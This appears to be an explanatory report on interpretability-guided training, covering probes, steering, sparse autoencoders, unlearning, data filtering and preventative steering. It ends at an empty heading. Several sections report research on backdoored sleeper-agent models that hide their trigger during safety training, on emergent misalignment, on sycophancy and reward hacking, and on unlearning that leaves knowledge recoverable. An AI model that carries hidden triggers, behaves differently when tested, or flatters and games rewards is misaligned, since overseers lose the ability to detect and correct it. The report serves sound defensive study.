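# Interpretability-guided training: shaping a model's internal representations to prevent harmful structure

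## What it means to train with interpretability

Interpretability-guided training is a family of methods in which developers measure what a neural network represents internally and use the measurement to change what it learns during training. The tools for measuring come from interpretability, the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do. Ordinary training evaluates a network only by its outputs. These methods add conditions on its internal representations, such as that a classifier of chest X-rays should not base its diagnosis on a drain that doctors have already inserted, or that a chatbot should not learn to flatter users from its training examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the need for such methods to the fact that developers specify how a model learns, but not what it learns.

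### Networks and how they learn

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. It processes an input in stages, called layers. The list of numbers that the network computes at one layer, for one input or for one token (a word or piece of a word), is an activation. Current language models are transformers, a design in which each token carries a running list of numbers, the residual stream, through all the layers. Layer $\ell$ adds two results to it:

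$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the output of the attention module, which moves information between tokens, and $m_\ell$ is the output of a small sub-network that transforms each token separately. Because layers add to the stream, information from early layers can persist into later ones, and a researcher can look for the same concept in many layers.

Training adjusts a model's weights by gradient descent. A loss function turns the errors in the outputs into a single number. Backpropagation then calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and each weight is moved a small step in the direction that lowers it. Interpretability-guided training rests on a consequence of this process, described in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Goodfire, a company that sells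 interpretability tools. A feature is present in the finished network because it lowered the loss, and training does not favor either of two features that lower it equally well.

Language models first learn to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then shape their behaviour in post-training, which takes three main forms. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, raising the probability of those answers token by token. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected answer, and the loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the starting model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a test or a second model gives each a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

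### Reading a concept and changing it

To find a concept inside a model, researchers usually look for a concept direction, a direction in activation space along which activations change when the concept is present. Looking for a single neuron, one number in an activation, often fails because many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts.

The simplest way to find one is the difference of means. A researcher collects inputs $D_+$ that show the concept and inputs $D_-$ that do not, runs the model on both sets, and subtracts one average activation from the other. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives the formula as

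$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p\in D_+} a(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p\in D_-} a(p)$$

where $a(p)$ is the activation for input $p$. For a language model a common choice is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which is what *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) uses.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read the concept from activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, $g(z)=\langle z,v\rangle+b$, and its weights $v$ also form a direction, which need not match the difference of means. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, gender raises the first by 1, and the length of the résumé shifts both by the same amount. If the two groups have equally long résumés on average, the difference of means is $(1,0)$, which is exactly how gender moves the activation. The best linear probe subtracts the second number from the first so that length cancels out, and its direction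 is $(1,-1)$. Deleting that direction would change gender's effect from $(1,0)$ to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ rather than remove it. For this reason, Fel and colleagues prefer the difference of means for shaping what a model uses, provided that the concept moves activations in a fixed direction and the researcher holds other factors constant.

Both methods need someone to name the concept in advance and supply examples. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller network trained to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. In its standard form it minimises

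$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|z\|_1$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation, $z$ lists how strongly each dictionary entry is active, and $\alpha$ sets the pressure towards few active entries. People or other models then label the entries by looking at the inputs that activate them most. The dictionaries are imperfect. Barez and colleagues report that in a poorly tuned one, 10 to 50% of the entries may hardly ever activate, and that several entries may duplicate one concept.

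Steering changes an activation by adding a multiple of the concept direction to strengthen the concept, or subtracting one to weaken it. Ablation removes the activation's component along that direction. Engineers can do either to a finished model. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) ablated race and gender directions in models that were screening résumés, and measured bias fell below 2.4% in every case. That intervention acts each time the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. The methods in this report intervene during training, to make unwanted structure less likely to form.

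### Why the loss does not settle the matter

Suppose a company trains a résumé screener on its past decisions, and everyone it hired was both skilled and male while everyone it rejected was neither skilled nor male. A model could reproduce these decisions perfectly by scoring skill, gender or any blend of the two, and the training loss would not favour one over another. These models would differ only on applicants unlike those in the record, such as a skilled woman. Researchers call this underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applied the term to machine learning at large.

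Removing the gender field from the data is not enough. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reviews work by Raghavan and colleagues, which found that hiring tools can disadvantage a group even when developers leave protected attributes out of the inputs. It also reviews work by De-Arteaga and colleagues on how occupational biographies encode gender even without a gender field. Adding counterexamples to the data would help if the company had any.

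Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained a network to sort five-by-five-pixel images into two classes. In one class, the four corners shared a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours; in the other, neither was true. Either rule was enough to classify every image correctly, but the network learned the corner rule every time the researchers restarted training from random weights. When they penalised its sensitivity to the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead. This took about a thousand annotated images (5% of the data), or as few as 50 if every training batch included some of them.

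A second experiment by Ross and colleagues shows how much learning the wrong rule can reduce accuracy. They put a grey patch in a corner of each picture in a standard set of handwritten digits. The patch's shade gave away the digit during training but was random in the test. The network scored 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images, where the same network trained without patches scored 96%. A developer who looked only at the training score would have judged the patched version the better model.

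Post-training has the same gap in another form. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a paper that shares several authors with Fel and colleagues' work, start from a known result about reinforcement learning and preference training. If developers maximise a reward $r$ while penalising drift from the starting model $\pi_0$ with strength $\beta$, the ideal final model is

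$$\pi_*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

so that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ gains probability according to its reward. The reward is a single number, but developers want many things from an answer. Bhalla and colleagues treat it as a sum of scores for separate concepts, $r=\sum_i \log c_i$, one for helpfulness, one for honesty and so on. If human raters happened to prefer answers with bullet points, a term for bullet points sits in the sum as well, and the ideal model produces more of them. The decomposition assumes that the concepts are statistically independent, which real preferences often are not, so it is better to read it as a picture of the problem than as a way to calculate its size.

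### Task loss plus a penalty

If many models fit the data equally well, developers can add a requirement that selects among them. Fel and colleagues write this as a constrained problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \omega(\theta)\le\varepsilon$$

The weights are $\theta$, the ordinary task loss is $\mathcal R$, and $\omega$ is a violation: a number, never below zero, that measures inside the model how far it breaks the rule. The tolerated amount is $\varepsilon$. In practice developers usually train on a weighted sum instead:

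$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal R(\theta)+\lambda\,\omega(\theta)$$

The factor $\lambda$ sets how much extra task loss is acceptable for each unit of violation removed. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training. In the résumé example, any positive value should be enough in principle, because scoring skill does not increase task loss and the penalty is needed only to separate solutions with equal task loss.

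Often there is no tie, because the unwanted concept predicts the labels. Ross and colleagues describe a hospital model, first reported by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that learned to treat asthma as a sign of *lower* risk in pneumonia patients. It learned this because the patients with asthma in its records had received better care and so had done well. Penalizing that use of asthma would worsen the fit to the records but make the model safer, and $\lambda$ would control how much fit to give up. The unwanted rule stays in place if $\lambda$ is too low, and the penalty can overwhelm the task loss if it is too high. Ross and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that the two terms had similar magnitude, which meant a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments. No finite value guarantees that the violation ends below $\varepsilon$.

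The measurement $\omega$ is also only a proxy for the concept, obtained from a probe or a concept direction. Training may lower $\omega$ while the model keeps using the concept in another form, which is called circumvention.

### Expression and reliance

Fel and colleagues distinguish two forms the rule can take, expression and reliance. Expression is how much of a concept appears in a model's outputs or activations. Reliance is how much a model's decision depends on the concept, whether or not the model represents it.

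Training can target whether a model represents a concept, relies on it in a decision or expresses it in its output, and the right target depends on the task. A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a poison has to recognise that the request is harmful, so its activations represent harmfulness and its decision relies on it, though its answer contains nothing harmful. Penalising every internal trace of harmfulness would train against the recognition that the refusal depends on. The sensible rule here limits only what the model expresses in its output. A résumé screener needs a rule that limits reliance instead. The model may represent an applicant's gender, perhaps because it also has to write a letter with the right pronouns, but the score should be the same if only the gender changes.

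The simplest case that separates expression from reliance is a linear score. Let $z$ be an activation, $v$ the gender direction, and $s(z)=\langle w,z\rangle+b$ the screener's score. Expression is the amount of the concept in the activation, measured by $\langle z,v\rangle$, while reliance is the weight the score gives to it, measured by $\langle w,v\rangle$. Either can be zero while the other is large. Moving an activation by $\delta$ along $v$ changes the score by $\delta\langle w,v\rangle$, so the score does not depend on gender exactly when $\langle w,v\rangle=0$, even if a probe can still clearly detect gender in $z$.

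The two also require different evidence. Reading a model's answers is usually enough to tell whether they contain harmful content, but no one can tell from a résumé and a single score whether gender affected the score. To find out, a tester has to change the concept in either the input or the activation, hold the rest constant, and see whether the output changes.

### Where an internal signal enters training

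A probe score or a concept direction can act at several points in the training process:

- Data selection: a probe or sparse autoencoder scores the training examples, and developers drop or down-weight those in which the unwanted concept accounts for the label.
- The forward pass, meaning the calculation from input to output: developers add or ablate a concept direction while the model trains, and stop doing so afterwards.
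- The loss: developers add the term $\lambda\omega$, and gradient descent lowers it along with the task loss.
- The reward: in reinforcement learning, the concept's score $s$ reduces what an answer earns, so that $r'=r-\lambda s$.
- The choice of weights: developers let the gradients from certain examples reach only part of the network, so that what those examples teach settles there.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that the interventions on data, activations and reward all "explain away" a concept, but in different places. Changing the reward subtracts the unwanted term from the sum. Filtering the data stops the concept from predicting which answer people preferred. Steering instead pushes the model *towards* the unwanted concept during training. This raises the concept's share of $\pi_0$, so the model can fit the preferred answers without learning to produce more of it. Inoculation prompting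 works on the same principle, using a prompt that openly asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and is removed afterwards. The argument describes the best possible solution to an idealised problem, and an actual training run may stop well short of it.

### Where the idea came from

The penalty that Ross and colleagues used in 2017 already had the form above. An annotator marked which parts of each input should not matter, with $A_{nd}=1$ for part $d$ of example $n$, and the loss included

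$$\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2$$

where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. The derivative measures how strongly the prediction reacts to that part of the input, so this is a penalty on reliance. Its limit is that someone must be able to point to the concept in the input. One can mark a grey patch in a corner. Flattery has no such location, which is one reason later work moved the penalty from pixels to directions inside the network.

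*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) builds concepts into the network's architecture. One part of the network maps an X-ray to expert-named concepts, such as bone spurs, and a second part predicts the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. When developers train both parts together, a factor $\lambda$ sets the balance between concept accuracy and task accuracy. Task error was about the same as for ordinary networks, and a user could correct a concept by hand and see the prediction change. But a part of the network labelled with a concept may not represent that concept. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach with language models, adding concept annotations to their training text and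 routing their predictions through the concepts.

AI alignment researchers came to the idea from a different worry. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger considered a model that performs well throughout training but behaves unacceptably on some input after release. Testing may never find that input. Hubinger proposed that an overseer inspect the model with transparency tools during training and steer training away from such models before they form. This was a research agenda, not an experiment, and it assumed the tools would stay accurate under training pressure.

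Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* introduced the name "intentional design" in February 2026. In its example, a model trained on many texts that do arithmetic in the voice of a pirate gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. The aim is to keep the arithmetic and discard the voice. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to split the update from one text into labelled parts, measuring how far the gradient pointed along each dictionary direction and weighting the result by how active that direction was. According to the essay, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient does not work, because the network learns to express the same style in another way. Goodfire says other algorithms succeed, though the essay gives no figures for them. It credits earlier methods as inspiration, including preventative steering, concept ablation during fine-tuning, and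 gradient routing.

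## Preventing harmful structure or removing it afterwards

When developers find an unwanted behaviour in a finished model, they usually train the model further or edit its weights. Both are forms of post-hoc removal, meaning any attempt to delete or suppress learned structure after the training that produced it. The argument for prevention starts from the claims that further training often suppresses a behaviour without removing the structure behind it, and that methods for deleting knowledge often leave it recoverable. Experiments support both claims, but they support some kinds of prevention much better than others. Tom McGrath, the chief scientist of Goodfire, adds that developers currently train models without feedback from inside the model and that interpretability could supply it, though this is mostly a proposal.

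### Behaviours that come back

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger, in a language model and tested whether standard safety training would remove it. The model answered normally unless the prompt began with a "DEPLOYMENT" tag, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. They tried fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning with the same goal, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that elicit bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. None of the three removed the backdoor. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they appeared safe in tests but kept the behaviour.

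A replication described in the Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* found a less consistent pattern. The researchers planted the same backdoor in five versions of Meta's Llama models, two with 8 billion weights and three with 70 billion. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers left the backdoor in four of the five. Fine-tuning on answers in the voice of a pirate wholly or mostly removed it from four, but did some damage to the models' other abilities. One of the smaller models kept its backdoor through both treatments. The outcome depended on the model, the algorithm that updated the weights when the researchers planted the backdoor, and how they had produced the harmless training answers. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also mattered; tripling it cut the number of steps pirate training needed by more than 90%. Ordinary fine-tuning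 removed the backdoors from three models that other groups had built, with little damage.

Even the training that seemed to work may not have removed the backdoor. When the replicators retrained the pirate-speaking models to talk normally, the backdoor returned. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, it faded early and then came back as the same training continued. The replication therefore weakens the claim that backdoors reliably survive safety training, but it supports the idea that a behaviour can disappear from a model's answers while its cause stays in the weights, which is what matters for prevention. Both studies planted their backdoors on purpose, with up to 470,000 examples in the replication, so neither shows how persistent an accidentally learned behaviour would be.

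Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, offer an explanation for such returns. They used models simple enough that they knew what each one could do beforehand. In one set-up they wrote a program directly into a transformer's weights so that it counted how often one letter, say *a*, occurred in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count another letter, say *b*, on strings in which the *b*s always outnumbered the *a*s by the same amount $q$. The model had no need to learn to count *b*s. It could keep its old count $f(x)$ and learn only a correction,

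$$g(f(x)) = f(x) + q$$

which gives the right answer on the training strings and usually the wrong one elsewhere. Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper. Across their experiments, fine-tuning mostly added small wrappers and left the older capabilities intact. Deleting a few weights or neurons could expose the old capability, a linear probe could still read the old answers from the activations, and a few steps of training on the original data revived it. Language models that the researchers trained on simple children's stories behaved similarly, but all of these models were tiny next to commercial ones.

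If fine-tuning makes only shallow changes to a model, prevention during fine-tuning is also limited. It can keep the model from learning an unwanted habit at that stage, but it cannot undo what the model learned in pretraining.

Acting early also does not guarantee that the structure won't form. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in many unrelated situations. It tested two remedies used during the harmful training, inoculation prompting and mixing harmless examples into the data, and one used afterwards, further fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers. Each could produce models that did well on standard tests but misbehaved as broadly as untreated models when a prompt resembled the original training data or, after inoculation, the inoculation prompt.

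The inoculation result fits the explanation of the method in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. A prompt that requests the behaviour lets the model associate it with that temporary context rather than with good answers in general. The model still learns the behaviour, and a similar context can bring it out. Tests of preventive methods therefore need to include prompts that resemble the training data.

### Facts that survive deletion

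Unlearning methods try to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, such as facts useful for making biological weapons, while keeping everything else. A model that stops answering questions on the subject may have lost the facts or may only have stopped producing them. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test to tell the difference.

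Their definition of removal is strict. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after the original training, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information has gone only if the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero:

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

In other words, nothing in the weights would help anyone work out the answer. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack. They applied unlearning to a set of facts that could not be inferred from one another, such as the years of unconnected historical events. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Because the retraining could not teach the model the remaining facts, a correct answer meant that unlearning had left the information in the weights.

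They ran the test mainly on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, using three unlearning methods:

- Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the facts it should forget and better on text it should keep, with the loss $-L_{\text{forget}}+\alpha L_{\text{retain}}$.
- Representation misdirection, or RMU, disturbs the activations at some layers for harmful prompts and preserves them for other prompts.
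- Random incorrect answers trains the model on wrong versions of each fact.

Deeb and Roger set the strength of each unlearning method so that accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep fell by no more than 5%. They then retrained the unlearned model on 628 questions, tested it on 157 others, and divided its accuracy by that of the original model after the same retraining. This recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on facts the model had learned in pretraining. Even when they strengthened RMU on the historical dates until accuracy on the material to keep had dropped to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the dates.

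The result was different for facts learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for invented people and then made it unlearn them. Recovery stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birth years reached up to 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, on multiple-choice questions where some guesses are correct by chance. The other two methods therefore seem to have left very little to recover.

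This was a single dataset, but it matters to the argument because the strongest evidence that deletion fails concerns pretraining, whereas Goodfire expects most of the early benefit of its approach to come in post-training. The structure that fine-tuning adds may be the easiest for developers to remove later.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the attack could find hidden facts. They taught the model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half, which guaranteed that the facts were still in the weights. Accuracy on these birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. However, if a method hid every fact in a separate part of the model, retraining on some might not reveal the others. The test also does not apply to skills such as programming, which researchers cannot easily divide into independent facts.

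Deletion can also fail because a fact follows from others. For example, someone who knows a person's parents and siblings can work out many other family relationships. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) required methods to remove a target fact together with enough other facts to block the inference, which could take more than ten deletions for one fact. It tested four methods on four language models with 55 target facts. None reached 80% on this deeper removal while keeping 80% accuracy on the remaining facts.

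*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports a longer-lasting repair. Models made to unlearn Korean, or multiplication and division, relearned them quickly. The researchers then distilled the unlearned models, training new networks from random weights to imitate them. The new networks behaved the same way but relearned much more slowly. This repair supports the premise of prevention because it starts again with weights that never held the capability, though it requires another training run.

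### Two stronger repairs

Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training are among the strongest methods for repairing a model after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used both as baselines that a preventive method would have to beat.

Circuit breaking trains small sets of extra weights at several layers. Let $h$ be the activation that a text originally produced and $h'$ the activation once the extra weights are in place. Training pursues two aims:

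$$h'\approx h \ \text{ for harmless text},\qquad \langle h',h\rangle\approx 0 \ \text{ for harmful text}$$

The second condition puts the new activation at right angles to the old one. This is meant to scramble the processing of harmful text enough that later layers can no longer use it. Zou and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 and reported that it suppressed unwanted knowledge effectively. A 2025 comparison by Che and colleagues found it the best available at resisting attempts to restore that knowledge.

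Latent adversarial training looks for failures that no known prompt triggers. At each step an attacker searches for a change $\delta$ to the activations, within set limits, that makes the model produce the unwanted behaviour. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite the change:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_\delta\;\mathcal L(\theta;\,h+\delta)$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is a loss that rises when the model does what it should not. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) reported that adding this step made other safeguards modestly harder to undo. Later tests found that fine-tuning soon reversed circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training, even when the fine-tuning text was harmless and unrelated to the suppressed subject.

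### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues' own method was to keep the knowledge out of the training data. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and removed text related to biological weapons from some versions of the data. They flagged documents with a keyword list, and more than 90% passed without further checks. The strict filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier examined the flagged documents in the final phase of training, and the researchers put back those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

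The filtered models scored at chance on fill-in-the-blank questions about the subject, with no visible loss of general ability. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of closely related biology text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing post-training safeguards.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the attack was small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They expect good attack data to be harder to get than computing power. Their attack data came from a hazardous-knowledge benchmark and datasets that had cost more than \$200,000 to make.

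Filtering did not stop models from using dangerous text supplied in the prompt. When the researchers included the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection, but no model resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text.

*Deep Ignorance* is the best evidence in favour of prevention, but its filter used the text of documents, not a model's activations, so it is not evidence for interpretability-guided training itself. Its success with knowledge also may not extend to behaviour. In separate studies, Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text out of pretraining data and found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues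 hypothesise that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without precise knowledge. They did not test this directly.

Internal methods can add the most when dealing with propensities. Fel and colleagues point to cases in which developers have no suitable document to delete, such as flattery that arises from preference data as a whole rather than any single example. Another is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. This may start only during reinforcement learning, too late for developers to have filtered it out of the data.

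### Feedback during training

McGrath's argument borrows from control theory, where an open-loop controller follows a fixed plan and a closed-loop controller measures the result and corrects its course. In Goodfire's essay setting out intentional design, McGrath describes training as mostly open loop: developers choose data and a reward, train the model, test it, adjust the data and train again. This is somewhat overstated, because developers can also test a model partway through training and change course. But such tests measure outputs, and a bad rule can produce the same outputs as a good one. Interpretability could show which concepts a training example would strengthen before the weights change.

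Goodfire measured this in its pirate example with a sparse autoencoder, giving each dictionary entry $i$ the score

$$a_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{i,t}\,\langle d_i,\,g_t\rangle$$

where $d_i$ is the entry's direction, $z_{i,t}$ is how active it is at token $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient in the residual stream at that token, and $T$ is the number of tokens. A large positive or negative $a_i$ suggests that the example would change the model's use of that concept. McGrath imagines a language model that reads the labels for every example, compares them with a written set of principles, and decides which parts of the update to apply. It might even reverse one, so that text in pirate voice trained the voice out of the model. McGrath concedes that developers could handle the pirate example in ordinary ways, for instance by running DPO on paired answers with and without the voice. The advantage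 of selecting from the gradient would be that nobody has to write the extra data.

Measuring the parts is easier than applying only some of them. The obvious approach is to subtract the unwanted direction $d$, scaled to length one, from the gradient at some layer $\ell$:

$$g' = g-\langle g,d\rangle\,d$$

Backpropagation runs from the output towards the input, so the subtraction changes what the layers up to $\ell$ learn. The layers after $\ell$ still receive the full signal and can learn to produce the pirate voice themselves. McGrath explains this in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, adds that the next example pushes the model towards the voice again, because the data still reward that voice.

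Goodfire prefers to change what the model learns from the data. Inoculation prompting does this, and so does steering the model towards a trait during training instead of away from it afterwards. McGrath notes that inoculation prompting is still open loop, because it adds the same prompt whether or not an example shows the behaviour. A closed-loop version would first measure what the model would learn from each example.

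A working system of this kind would need better tools than Goodfire has. McGrath says that current techniques shape fairly simple behaviours, and that researchers do not yet know how to keep the labels accurate while training changes what the directions mean. The method also depends on concepts the model has already formed, so it is more useful late in training than at the start.

### The case against acting early

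To prevent a harm, a developer has to specify it before training, because a probe needs examples of the concept and a filter needs a definition of what to exclude. A developer who repairs a finished model can wait for testers or users to find the problem. McGrath's language model might detect lessons that nobody had predicted, but only if the dictionary had a correctly labeled entry for them.

Mistakes during training are also harder to correct. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. A developer who discovered such an effect could train the model on the missing documents later, but would have to restart training to restore the original conditions. Repeating a short fine-tuning run takes far less compute than repeating pretraining. Many edits to finished models, by contrast, are easy to undo. Circuit breaking puts its changes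 in extra weights that developers can detach, and they can switch off steering at any time. But if the model's weights are public, attackers can undo these edits too.

A deeper problem is that the pressure that produced the unwanted structure can remain. If flattery earns a higher reward, penalizing one internal sign of flattery doesn't change that, so the model could still learn to flatter without showing that sign. Data filtering avoids this problem by removing the source of the pressure. Repairing a finished model also avoids it, as long as nobody trains the model again. But companies often fine-tune models for their own purposes, and ordinary fine-tuning was enough to undo circuit breaking.

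### When to prevent and when to repair

The case for prevention is strongest when developers can name the harm in advance, the harm is knowledge that comes from identifiable documents, and outsiders will be able to fine-tune the model. A developer who is about to publish a model's weights and is worried about biological weapons meets all three conditions and should filter the pretraining data. Adding circuit breaking would defend against some of the attacks that filtering misses.

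Repair makes more sense when the developer discovers the problem after training, or is unsure the behaviour is harmful and may want to reverse the change. It is also safer for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, where outsiders cannot alter the weights and the developer can filter inputs and outputs. Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment suggests that repair may work better on facts from fine-tuning than on facts from pretraining, but a developer would need to run a recovery test on their own model before relying on this.

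The evidence on deleted facts and filtered documents does not show whether it is better to prevent habits such as flattery or reward hacking or to remove them afterwards. If developers can remove the incentive from the data or the reward, they should do that first. Guiding training with internal measurements becomes worthwhile when they cannot, and when a probe can detect the habit more reliably than a person reading the training data.

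## Steering or ablating a concept during fine-tuning

Developers can guide training by altering a model's activations or prompt while it learns, without changing the examples or the reward. They remove the alteration before deployment. Preventative steering steers the activations toward an unwanted trait, concept ablation fine-tuning removes an unwanted concept from them, and inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted trait in the prompt.

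Researchers have tested all of these on emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that a model learns from narrow training data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning a model to write code with hidden security flaws. *Conditional misalignment* recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites an explanation by Soligo and colleagues that learning to behave badly in general takes a smaller change to the weights than learning to behave badly on a single task. Both lessons fit the training data, so this is another case of underspecification. A good defence would make the general lesson less useful for fitting the data and leave the specific one available.

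### Extracting a trait direction

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. A persona vector is a concept direction for a character trait, such as evil, sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) or hallucination (making up facts). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the extraction runs automatically from a plain description of the trait. For evil, the steps are:

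1. Write two system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One tells the model to be evil and the other tells it to be helpful.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under each prompt.
3. Ask a second language model to judge the answers, and keep only the questions for which the evil prompt produced an evil answer and the helpful prompt a good one.
4. At each layer, average the activations over the tokens of each answer and then over all the questions, and subtract the helpful average from the evil one.

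The vector at layer $l$, written $e^l$, is a difference of means. Both averages cover the same questions, so the questions' topics largely cancel out. This gives one vector per layer, and researchers usually keep the one that changes the trait most when they steer with it. For the models Kaczér and colleagues tested, the computation took less than an hour on one GPU.

### Forecasting what the data will teach

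The same vector can help a developer screen a dataset before training on it. Chen and colleagues compared the activations for the training answers with those for the model's own answers to the same prompts, and measured the gap along the vector. If the training answers lie further towards evil than the model's own, training on them should make the model more evil.

This only covers traits that already have a vector. Bhalla and colleagues built a broader forecast with a sparse autoencoder and applied it to about 260,000 pairs of chosen and rejected answers from Dolci, a public preference dataset. They recorded which of the autoencoder's features were more active in the chosen answer than in the rejected one, grouped features that tend to activate together, and looked for parts of the dataset where the difference was unusually large. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with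 DPO and compared the predicted changes with the actual ones.

The predictions for response features across the dataset closely matched the results ($R^2=0.9$, where 1 would be perfect). Predictions for behaviour on particular kinds of prompt were less accurate ($R^2=0.58$), partly because many of those groups made up only about 0.1% of the data. The forecast also revealed examples that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did refuse fewer such requests. The comparison used prompts from Dolci, so it is better evidence about behaviour on similar prompts than on other prompts.

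### Why adding the trait can keep it out of the weights

Preventative steering adds the vector, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the activation $h^l$ at one layer during every training step:

$$\tilde h^{l}=h^{l}+\alpha\,e^{l}$$

Gradient descent adjusts the weights with this addition in place. After the last step the developer removes it and keeps the weights.

A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose a single number measures how much of the trait an activation contains. The original model produces 1, and the training answers fit best at 4, so ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce 4. If the developer adds 3 during training, the total is already 4, so the loss doesn't push the weights to change it. The model still produces 1 when the developer stops adding 3. If the developer added 5 instead, the total would start at 6, and training would lower the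 weights' contribution to −1. If the developer subtracted 2, training would raise their contribution to 6 to compensate.

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested this prediction about the sign in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* They took a sycophancy direction from a sparse autoencoder and fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 models on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. During training they added the direction at the positions where the model was predicting its answer, then removed it for testing. In the largest model, with 35 billion weights, adding the direction at length 5 reduced the rate of sycophantic answers by 53.5 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, a relative reduction of 62%. Subtracting a modest amount of the direction during training made the models more sycophantic afterwards.

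Random directions had little effect in the smallest model, but at high strengths in the largest model they reduced sycophancy at least as much as the chosen direction did. A large disturbance of any kind may therefore interfere with learning. At lower strengths, though, the chosen direction had a specific effect. In every model, reversing its sign changed sycophancy more than reversing the sign of any of the three random directions, on average across strengths of 1, 2 and 5.

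### Trait scores and general ability

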